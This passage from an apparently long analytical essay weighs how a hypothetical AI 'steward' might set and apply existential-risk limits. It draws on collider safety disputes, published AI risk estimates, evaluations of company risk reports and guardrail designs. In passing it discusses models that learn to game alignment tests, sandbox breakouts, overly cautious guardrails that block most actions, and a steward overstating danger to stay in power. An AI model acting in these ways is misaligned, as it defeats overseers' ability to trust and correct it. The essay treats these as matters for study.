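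Waiting may not lower the risk. In Clancy's main model, a pause delays the start of the dangerous period but not its end. If science also ends the danger, for example by providing better vaccines, a pause delays both and the period stays the same length. The experts' forecasts, which Clancy adjusts to exclude scenarios in which AI transforms the world, give some support for such an end. In the adjusted forecasts, the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity is 0.41% a year between 2030 and 2050 and falls to 0.13% later in the century. The superforecasters' figure falls only from 0.06% to 0.05%.

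Clancy also considers a programme that improves science but starts the dangerous period a year early. To make up for the early start, it would need to lower the annual extinction risk by about 2% for as long as the danger lasted. A year of science usually lowers ordinary mortality by only about 0.26%, so general progress probably wouldn't be enough unless it also ended the danger sooner.

Ord's paper for Forethought raises the possibility that faster progress could also bring forward humanity's end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's measure doesn't capture this loss, because if catastrophe is certain at any speed, acceleration doesn't change the chance of surviving forever. Ord concludes that we know too little about the link between progress and extinction to favour speeding up everything, and suggests advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

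A defender of faster progress could discount the future so heavily that humanity ending sooner hardly matters. Ord replies that this would be "robbing tomorrow to pay for today," as quoted in the online discussion *Responses to Toby Ord's 'critique' of progress studies?*. A steward might accept this if it cared only about people now living, but could not if it gave later generations equal weight.

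### Ten years at 0.2% or thirty at 0.1%

Suppose a steward can let a new technology develop quickly or slowly. The fast path takes ten years at an annual risk of 0.2%, and the slow path takes thirty years at 0.1%. Both lead to the same safer world. The total chance of catastrophe is $1-0.998^{10}$, or 2.0%, on the fast path and $1-0.999^{30}$, or 3.0%, on the slow path. The fast path is safer even though each of its years is twice as dangerous, and it brings higher incomes and better medicine 20 years sooner. A steward that capped annual risk at 0.15% would still have to choose the slow path.

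The answer depends on what happens after the first ten years:

| Path | Total risk over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Slow: 0.1% a year throughout | 3.0% |
| Fast: 0.2% for 10 years, then almost none | 2.0% |
| Fast: 0.2% for 10 years, then 0.05% a year | 3.0% |
| Fast: 0.2% a year throughout | 5.8% |

The fast path is safer over these thirty years if the annual risk then drops below 0.05%, a quarter of its earlier level. If the steward thinks the risk will either vanish after ten years or not fall at all, it needs to be about 75% confident that the risk will vanish. The steward would have to judge this before seeing whether the risk fell.

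The calculation also assumes that the danger is a state risk. If it instead came from ten experiments, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, spreading them over thirty years would leave the total risk at 2.0%. Slowing down would help only if people used the extra time to make the experiments safer. If they halved the danger of each one, the total would fall to 1.0%. For a steward concerned only with risk, the wait would then be worthwhile if other dangers added less than about 0.05% a year during the extra 20 years.

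### Evidence about which case is real

To tell a state risk from a transition risk, one can check whether the danger continues when nobody introduces anything new. Nuclear false alarms can occur in any year that the arsenals exist, so they are evidence of a state risk. If accidents instead cluster around first trials and launches, most of the danger is transition risk, and making the transition faster offers little protection.

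For transition risks, the steward would need to know how much a year of waiting reduces them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan points out that nobody has measured this for AI. He models an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the chance that people irreversibly lose control in this scenario is 75%. These figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurements.

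In one policy that Gan studies, a developer uses all its computing power for safety research before it resumes work on more capable systems. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a developer that resumes a year late can follow its original research path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use what this frees to continue the safety research. If safety research is productive enough, a version of this policy lowers the risk from 75% to 8%.

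That condition is hard to meet. To stay within the monthly risk limit in Gan's scenario, researchers must make the final system about 57 times safer, which means halving its danger almost six times. At the productivity he assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. If research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, which is too long under a rule that allows only 30 months for all of development. If research achieved nothing, waiting would only add risk, because existing systems would stay in use for longer.

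Researchers could test this by working on one fixed AI system and recording whether it fails safety tests less often each month. They would also need to check whether the improvements carry over to more powerful systems, since Gan's results depend heavily on that. A system that had learned to recognise the tests could pass more of them without being safer, so the tests would need to include situations it could not tell apart from ordinary use.

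If wealth lowers risk, spending on safety should rise faster than income, and the danger should then fall. Clancy cites signs that spending is rising this way. Health has taken a growing share of spending and research, and the cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. Scientists can also change direction quickly. About 5% of new academic papers published after May 2020 concerned Covid-19.

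This evidence is encouraging but limited. People who buy health care mostly protect themselves, while preventing extinction benefits everyone. Researchers also turned to Covid after it had begun killing people, and an extinction would leave nobody to respond. Better evidence would be a sustained rise in spending on dangers that have not yet caused a disaster, followed by fewer near misses even as the technologies became more powerful and more widely available.

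## Whether probabilities this small can be estimated

Near misses and spending trends can suggest whether a danger is growing, but a steward with a fixed limit also has to know how large the danger is. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year is far too small to check by waiting. To be 95% confident from experience alone that a catastrophe is rarer than that, people would need a record of about 300 million years without one, which is 1,500 times the 200,000 years for which *Homo sapiens* has certainly existed. A new technology has no such record, so the steward has to rely on an argument that it is safe, and that argument may be wrong.

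### The chance of a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, their figure holds only if their argument is sound. Call that figure $p$. Let $q$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, and $c$ the chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then

$$(1-q)\,p + q\,c$$

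The experts supply only $p$. The second term is the chance that they are wrong multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in that case. The total risk can't be lower than this term.

In the paper's example, experts put a risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their work contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader should therefore put the risk at one in a million or more, at least a thousand times the experts' figure. If these were yearly risks, the technology would be ten times safer than Russell's limit requires by the experts' estimate, but at least 100 times too dangerous by the reader's.

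The floor depends on both chances:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Floor if a flaw means a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe | Floor if it means 1 in 1,000 | Floor if it means 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |

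A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if papers in every journal received as much scrutiny as those in the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know a mistake can kill. Errors of theory are harder to catch because a whole field may share them. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity also heats it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left a reaction out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a fisherman.

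If a reported risk of one in a billion rests on a flawed analysis, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. With a reported risk of 10%, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower.

Another worry is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as dangerous. The unknown risks therefore cancel out in $R_1 - R_0$. The risks from an engineered pathogen don't, because people can describe how it might cause a catastrophe.

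Independent arguments can lower the floor. If two of them each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But it is hard to find arguments that don't share an assumption.

### The collider dispute

Physicists faced this problem in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract and absorb nuclei until it had consumed the Earth.

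Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that theory ruled out the collider turning the Earth into strange matter, because several unlikely things would all have to be true. They also noted that cosmic rays have caused about $10^{28}$ collisions between iron nuclei on the surface of the Moon without turning it into strange matter. From the Moon's survival, they calculated upper bounds on the chance of disaster over RHIC's planned ten years, ranging from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000 depending on their assumptions.

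The comparison with the Moon is incomplete because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would hit the Moon at nearly the speed of light and probably break up, while one made by two beams colliding head-on could be almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. These collisions could also make slow strangelets, which would end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. From this, they put the risk from RHIC below 2 in a billion a year, or 1 in 50 million over ten years, and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years."

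The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent disagreed. If the risk were as high as their bound allowed, running RHIC for 500 million years would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent also multiplied the published bounds by the six billion people then alive. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone amounts to an average of 120 deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance to 60,000. He argued that no government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 people, so the 1 in 50 million bound alone was not reassuring. Kent reported that De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd." Jaffe and colleagues first said a bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error," but withdrew such assurances after Kent criticised them.

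The physicists had a reasonable defence. An upper bound is not an estimate, and Kent accepts that the observations are consistent with zero risk. Jaffe and colleagues also said that they relied mainly on theory. But the case for safety then depends on how likely the theory is to be wrong. The bound from supernovae has the same problem, because deriving it takes about 30 steps. As Ord and colleagues note, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one. If the chance of disaster given a mistake is above about 1 in 1.5 million a year, the possibility of error adds more risk than the bound itself.

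Kent's own standard has the same difficulty. Starting from British rules on radioactive waste, he argued for a limit well below 1 in $10^{15}$ a year, and below 1 in $10^{22}$ if future generations count. If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, meeting even the looser limit would require the chance of disaster to be below one in a trillion when the argument fails. Kent expected people to call his limits utopian, and replied that more theoretical work and some cautious early experiments could have greatly tightened the bounds on RHIC.

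### Later arguments from cosmic rays

Only survivors can examine their own past, which may bias risk estimates based on the record of cosmic rays or of *Homo sapiens*. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this bias by using the date of Earth's formation. They argued that if catastrophes were frequent, most civilizations would have arisen earlier than ours. They concluded that natural events destroy or sterilize a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. Since collisions in nature outnumber those in accelerators by at least a thousand to one, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

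Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, found an error in this correction. A strangelet can destroy a planet only once the planet exists, so a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years doesn't depend on when it formed. The date Earth formed is therefore not evidence about the risk. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes. They use the date mainly for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would also stop planets from forming. For strangelets and black holes, they cite the survival of other planets and very old stars. RHIC had been running for five years before anyone published a correction for the survival bias.

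Some people feared that the next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva, would create tiny black holes. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already produced as many comparable collisions as about 100,000 LHC research programmes would. They expected any tiny black hole to evaporate at once, although nobody has observed this. If black holes didn't evaporate but carried an electric charge, those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which have both survived. Neutral ones could pass through both, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. Any black hole that could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed those stars long before they reached their observed ages.

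Ord and colleagues praised the technical paper behind this review because each of its arguments matters only if the one before it fails, but they didn't think it settled the question. If people would accept an average of 1,000 deaths, and only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments this good contains a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. Nobody had made a case for such a figure. The LHC's years of operation since then without disaster are weak evidence of safety, because even at a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, it would have had about a 98% chance of avoiding disaster so far.

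Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the 2008 review, once spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That figure may be right if the theory is right, but anyone who used it as the total risk would have to be almost infinitely sure of the theory.

### What engineers can count

Engineers can estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by counting how often parts fail. Suppose an aircraft has two control systems and needs only one of them. If each fails once in 100,000 flight-hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. That is a tenth of the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure. If 1% of failures disable both systems, perhaps through a shared power supply, the rate rises to about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit.

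So the tiny probability depends on an assumption here too, but one that experience can test. Airlines would notice if paired systems kept failing together. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a method this way, by comparing its predictions of small, common accidents with the accident record.

AI provides far less data to estimate from. Incidents happen, but nobody knows what fraction of them could have grown into a catastrophe. Developers also keep replacing their models, and a record gathered on one may not apply to the next. An AI model, unlike a pump, might also perform better because someone is testing it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk of losing control of AI, even for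 the coming months.

The April 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues describes a more basic gap, the difficulty of anticipating misuse, but proposes no specific solutions. What a model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other systems it works with. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A risk estimate that leaves out one route to disaster is too low by the full risk of that route.

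### Estimates of the risk from AI

Published estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore come mostly from judgement. Two of the figures below are Geoffrey Hinton's, as quoted in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025).

| Source | What the figure covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | The race to build AI plays a central part in human extinction | About 2% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | 10% |
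| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years | 10% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction within ten years | Above 10% |
| Amodei | AI causes a catastrophe, no period given | 25% |
| Hinton, April 2024 | The "existential threat," no period given | Above 50% |
| Gan's full-speed scenario | People irreversibly lose control of AI | 75% |

Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. Hinton's two figures could both be right, since one covers 20 years and the other has no stated period.

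But estimates still differ widely when everyone answers the same question. In the tournament that Clancy used, the experts' estimate of the added extinction risk from biological dangers was about 140 times the superforecasters', even though the two groups had debated each other. Nobody in either group had a record of predicting extinctions.

All the figures in the table are far above Russell's limit. Even Aaronson's 2%, spread over a century, is 20,000 times too high, before counting any dangers that AI might prevent. A strict limit is easier to use for blocking a technology than for approving one, because rough judgement can show that a risk is probably too high, but showing that it is low enough takes an almost flawless argument.

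AI companies' own reports mostly describe risk in words instead of numbers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk of harmful actions by the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible." Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger that a model has harmful tendencies its developers did not intend. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without anyone knowing. If one were, Anthropic thinks catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated."

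Suppose such phrases mean 5% and 60%. There would then be a 2% chance of a misaligned model whose harm the company would fail to prevent. If only one in a thousand such models caused an existential catastrophe, the risk would be 1 in 50,000. If that risk applied to a single year, it would be 2,000 times Russell's limit. These numbers are invented, but no ordinary reading of "unlikely" is close to 1 in 100 million.

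METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In terms of Ord's formula, they accepted the conclusion as a best guess but saw a substantial chance that the argument for it was flawed.

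METR had more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could have helped competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the assessment, even though independent checking is one of the best ways to find errors.

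### Limits on earlier warning signs

A steward could instead limit how often an earlier, measurable event happens. Nuclear regulators do this with core damage, which is much more common than an accident that kills many people. For AI, the event might be a model breaking out of a sandbox, the closed environment where developers test it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots real incidents by how deceptive the AI agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what its user intended.

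Suppose a kind of catastrophe can only begin with a breakout. About 3,000 test runs without a breakout would show with 95% confidence that breakouts happen in fewer than 1 run in 1,000. To keep the risk per run below 1 in 100 million, the chance that a breakout leads to catastrophe would then have to be below 1 in 100,000. That figure still needs an argument, but it is much easier to defend than 1 in 100 million. The steward would also have to limit the number of runs, since a million runs at 1 in 100 million each would add up to a 1% risk.

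This approach works only while people can measure the warning sign. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities AI systems need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Experts may also disagree about whether a system has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A steward that waited for experts to agree could lose the time the warning was meant to provide.

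### Safety margins

Engineers often deal with uncertainty by adding a margin, such as by building a bridge to carry several times its expected load. A steward could similarly require an estimated risk to be at most a tenth of its limit. But a margin does little to protect against flawed arguments. In the example from *Probing the Improbable*, cutting the experts' figure from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 billion lowers the total risk by less than 0.1%, because nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the experts' argument is wrong.

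A safety margin helps more if it reduces the risk that remains because the safety argument could be wrong. The steward could require a second safety argument based on different evidence, or have one team look for ways to cause a disaster while another defends the design. It could also start with a small version of the technology in a place where a failure would do limited harm, which would reduce the chance of catastrophe even if the safety argument were wrong.

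### Whether a rough number is better than none

A steward that can't avoid a choice has to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice with risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues against giving up on probabilities by comparing AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Like people assessing the risks of AI, those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on.

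The collider dispute supports this reply. Nobody knew the true risk, which may well have been zero, but multiplying an upper bound on it by the world's population showed that the bound offered little reassurance. The calculation required only a rough number, and it led the physicists to withdraw a bad claim.

A number can also make it harder to notice that an argument is missing, so a rough estimate is useful only if readers can see the reasoning behind it. Kent could find no calculation behind Compton's claim that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was just under three in a million. The scientists' analysis gave physical reasons why a runaway reaction shouldn't happen, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested decades later that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head."

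The precision a steward needs also depends on its risk limit. If it followed Jones's cut-off of about 1.7% a year, it would only have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk, which is already hard when the risk comes from AI. Under Bostrom's exchange rate, it might have to distinguish one in a billion from two in a billion, and no known method can do that for a new technology.

### What a more capable steward could improve

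A steward much more capable than people could remove many ordinary errors. It could check every step of a calculation, test thousands of alternative models and watch for near misses worldwide. It might also find new physical or biological evidence that rules out a danger, as the white dwarfs did for some kinds of black hole.

The steward could not observe how often humanity goes extinct. Intelligence alone wouldn't reveal a law of nature that no existing evidence points to, just as better arithmetic wouldn't have corrected Kelvin's error. A thousand copies of the steward wouldn't provide independent opinions, because they could all share the same blind spot. And no argument can fully allow for its own unsoundness, as Ord and colleagues point out, because that would take a further argument, which could also be flawed.

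The steward could build a track record by forecasting everyday events. To show with 95% confidence that events it rates at 1 in 100 million are that rare, it would need about 300 million such forecasts with none of the events happening. A powerful AI could perhaps manage this for computer faults or other routine events. People would still have to judge whether its accuracy carried over to a technology nobody had used before.

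People would also have to ask whether the steward was honest. Suppose it reports that a technology has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, and its makers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is mistaken or deceiving them. If the technology's chance of causing a catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000 in that case, the makers should put the overall risk at about one in a million. They could not go much lower without better evidence that they could trust the steward, even if its reasoning improved.

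## How an AI steward would apply a limit

Even a steward with trustworthy risk estimates would need a rule for turning them into decisions. The answers so far reduce to four rules. Suppose the steward picks a set $S$ of proposed projects to allow. Let $B(S)$ be their total benefit, $r_t(S)$ the existential risk they add in year $t$, and $\Delta R(S)$ the existential risk they add over a century, which is $R_1 - R_0$ for the whole set.

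- Risk first: $\min \Delta R(S)$, using $B(S)$ only to break ties.
- Penalty: $\max\,[B(S) - \lambda\,\Delta R(S)]$, where $\lambda$ is the price of a certain catastrophe.
- Yearly limit: $\max B(S)$ subject to $r_t(S) \le L$ in every year.
- Budget: $\max B(S)$ subject to $\Delta R(S) \le K$.

### Four projects

Four hypothetical projects show how much these rules differ. The first is a disease-resistant crop. The second is a stockpile of vaccines against engineered viruses. The stockpile costs more than it earns, and it is dangerous in its first year, because researchers have to make the viruses before they can make the vaccines, but protective afterwards. The third is a cheap gene synthesiser that lets anyone make DNA at home. The fourth is an AI research system whose risk all comes at launch.

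| Project | Net benefit | Added risk, first year | Added risk, each later year | Added risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | $0.5 trillion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Vaccine stockpile | −$1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | −1 in a million | −1 in 11,000 |
| Gene synthesiser | $5 trillion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI research system | $30 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | none | 1 in 1,000 |

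For the penalty, let $\lambda$ be $80,000 trillion, or $10 million for each of eight billion lives. Let the yearly limit be Russell's 1 in 100 million, and let the budget allow 1 in 1,000 of added risk over the century. The rules then give these decisions:

| | Risk first | Penalty | Yearly limit | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | block | allow | allow | allow |
| Vaccine stockpile | allow | allow | block | allow |
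| Gene synthesiser | block | allow | block | allow |
| AI research system | block | block | block | allow |
| Total net benefit | −$1 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $34.5 trillion |
| Change in risk over the century | −1 in 11,000 | −1 in 13,000 | +1 in 10 million | +1 in 1,100 |

The risk-first steward gives up a crop worth $500 billion to avoid a risk of 1 in 10 million. No two sets of projects carry exactly the same risk, so it never uses its tie-break. The steward with a yearly limit blocks the stockpile, the only project that would make humanity safer, because its first-year risk exceeds the limit.

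The steward with a budget builds the vaccine stockpile only because doing so makes room in the budget for the gene synthesiser. If nobody had proposed the AI system, the other projects would fit easily within the budget, and the steward would save the trillion dollars by not making the vaccines, even though the safety they provide is worth about $7 trillion at $10 million a life. A steward following a limit or a budget places no value on safety beyond what the rule requires.

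The penalty avoids this, but its decisions depend on the price. Below $3.75 million a life, the steward would allow the AI system. Above $625 million a life, it would block even the crop and make the same decisions as the risk-first steward. Growiec and Prettner's assumptions imply a price of $690 million, which is above that level. A steward could also combine two rules, subtracting a price for risk and refusing any set of projects that exceeds the budget. For these four projects, that gives the same decisions as the penalty alone.

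### Guardrails with a harm threshold

AI researchers have proposed systems that would apply a limit of this kind to one action at a time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general plan. A world model predicts what an AI system's actions would do, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper bound on the chance that it won't. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so the model has to cover every relevant effect and should overstate the danger where it can't be exact.

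Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison gives reason to hope that better theory can reduce risk, but bridge engineers had many collapses to learn from.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes how a verifier might bound the chance of harm without knowing which theory of the world is true. Several theories may fit the evidence, and a majority vote among them could overrule the correct one. The guardrail therefore uses the plausible theory that gives the highest probability of harm, and rejects an action if that probability is above a threshold.

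Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, tried to put the general plan into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the agency originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verifiable "gatekeepers". The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that the agency narrowed its focus to tools and cybersecurity in May 2026. ARIA also cancelled the part of the programme closest to a steward, which would have given £18 million to a non-profit to help develop a general-purpose system.

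Bengio's *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a different design, a "Scientist AI" that would make predictions without pursuing goals. It could check another AI's proposed actions and reject any whose probability of harm crossed a set threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the design's safety. Developers would train the predictor only to explain a fixed body of data and would never reward it for the effects of its predictions, so a steward built this way would have no stake in its own risk estimates. Separate code, which people can audit, would apply the threshold.

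By their theorem, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers: the share of dangerous predictors among equally accurate ones before training, and the factor by which training could raise that share. They expect the initial share to be tiny, because a dangerous predictor has to make many errors that all serve the same harmful end. In their illustration, causing severe harm to 100 users takes 10,000 wrong safety judgements. If these errors are independent and each has a 1% chance, the probability that all of them occur is $10^{-20000}$.

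Errors with a common cause are not independent, though, and Bengio and colleagues say their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also say nobody can directly compute either number in practice. The argument gives a reason to expect such a predictor to be safe, but it doesn't give a probability to compare with a limit of 1 in 100 million. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

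### When the world is already over the limit

Ord's estimates imply a present annual risk of 0.18%, which is 180,000 times Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million. A steward told to keep total risk below that limit would have no permitted option. Even blocking every human activity wouldn't be enough, because Ord's estimate of natural risk alone is about 100 times the limit. If the steward were told to get as close to the limit as it could, it would behave like the risk-first steward and block everything that added any risk.

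The obvious fix is to count only added risk, as the four formulas above do. The 2026 design does this too. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the chance of harm, compared with withholding it, by at least a threshold amount.

One drawback is that the steward could obey its limit while the existing danger stayed at 0.18% a year, so it would need a separate instruction to reduce that danger. The comparison also assumes that refusing is safe. Bengio and colleagues write that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis. A steward would face such cases constantly. For example, blocking the vaccine stockpile would leave people exposed to engineered viruses.

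The 2026 design measures the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of harm and the probability of no harm. For small risks, raising the log-odds by 0.01 raises the risk by about 1% of its previous value, so the same threshold allows more added risk when the background risk is higher. A threshold of 0.01 would let a project add a risk of about 1 in 55,000 at today's background risk of 0.18% a year, but only 1 in 100 million if all background risk were natural. The steward would therefore tolerate 1,800 times as much added risk today. To hold each project to 1 in 100 million now, the steward's makers would have to set the threshold near 0.0000056 and raise it as the world became safer.

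### Small risks that pass one at a time

A thousand projects like the crop would each pass Russell's limit, but their combined risk would be 100 times the limit. The formulas avoid this by judging whole sets of projects, but in practice applications arrive separately. Guardrails that check single actions also miss cumulative risk. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent with a 10% chance of harm at each of 25 steps has about a 93% chance of being harmed at least once.

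An AI steward should keep a running total of risk, because many acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable effect. The 2026 design therefore has one threshold for each release and another for everything the system does over time. It suggests allocating the overall allowance either in fixed portions or through a running account, but leaves the details to later work.

The steward could charge for risk so that early, trivial projects don't use up the budget. In the example, any price between about $1.4 million and $3.75 million a life leads to the same four decisions as the budget of 1 in 1,000. Below that range the vaccines aren't worth their cost, and above it the AI system isn't worth its risk. The steward could publish a price, allow every project that is worth more than the price of the risk it adds, and raise the price if the budget starts to run out too quickly. But to set the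 price, it has to guess what people will want to build decades from now. It also has to weigh lives against money, which many people would want a fixed limit to avoid.

Some projects are riskier together than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose a gene synthesiser and an AI that designs viruses each add a risk of 1 in a billion a year alone, but 1 in a million together. Whichever comes second looks a thousand times more dangerous than the first, so the steward blocks it, even if it is the more useful of the two. To avoid this, the steward would have to review old approvals whenever a new project arrives, so no company could count on keeping its permission. Checking every combination would also be a lot of work, because thirty projects can form more than a billion different sets.

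### How sure the steward has to be

A steward that had to be certain of staying within its limit would never finish checking. The mathematics in the 2024 paper shows why. The guardrail's designers choose $\delta$, the chance they will accept that the bound on harm fails. The guardrail must then consider every theory whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all more probable theories. For the guarantee to hold, $\alpha$ has to satisfy

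$$\alpha < \delta \times P(\text{true theory})$$

where the last term is the weight that the true theory had before the system saw any evidence. If that weight was 1 in 1,000 and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, $\alpha$ must be below 1 in 100,000. As $\delta$ approaches zero, so does $\alpha$, and the guardrail has to take ever stranger theories into account. Some theory will always predict that the new crop ends the world.

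Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simple game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds and earned rewards, but any reward above a certain size caused an explosion that ended the game. They ran 10,000 games for different settings. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With $\alpha$ close to one, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averaged the theories' predictions. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems.

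The steward should accept some chance of being wrong and stop checking when another check would cost more than it is worth. Suppose a project is worth $10 billion a month and has a 1 in 100 chance of a hidden flaw, and that such a flaw would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Each month of checking halves the chance that a flaw remains. If each life is valued at $10 million, the first month of checks is worth $400 billion. After six months, another month would be worth only about $6 billion, less than the $10 billion lost by delaying the project, so the steward should approve it at a remaining risk of 1 in 6.4 million. A steward that had to bring this risk below 1 in 100 million would take ten months, and one that had to remove it completely would never approve the project.

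Accepting a chance of error also has a drawback. Ord and colleagues showed that it sets a minimum for the total risk, and a strict limit may be lower than that minimum.

### The steward's own risk

A steward could break its own limit just by existing. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of failing catastrophically or making its restrictions permanent, that risk would be 10,000 times Russell's limit. A steward that treated itself like any other project would then have to shut itself down.

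The steward could still be worth having if it removed more risk than it added. If it halved the present risk of 0.18% a year, it would remove 0.09%, nine times what it added. The fix is to count the steward's own risk along with every other risk, and to retire the steward once it adds more risk than it removes. If the danger it can remove halved every 20 years, that would happen after about 63 years.

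Outside auditors would have to make this calculation, because a steward that wanted to stay in power could overstate the remaining danger. Their estimates would probably be less accurate than the steward's, and if they underestimated the danger, retiring the steward would leave a gap in protection.

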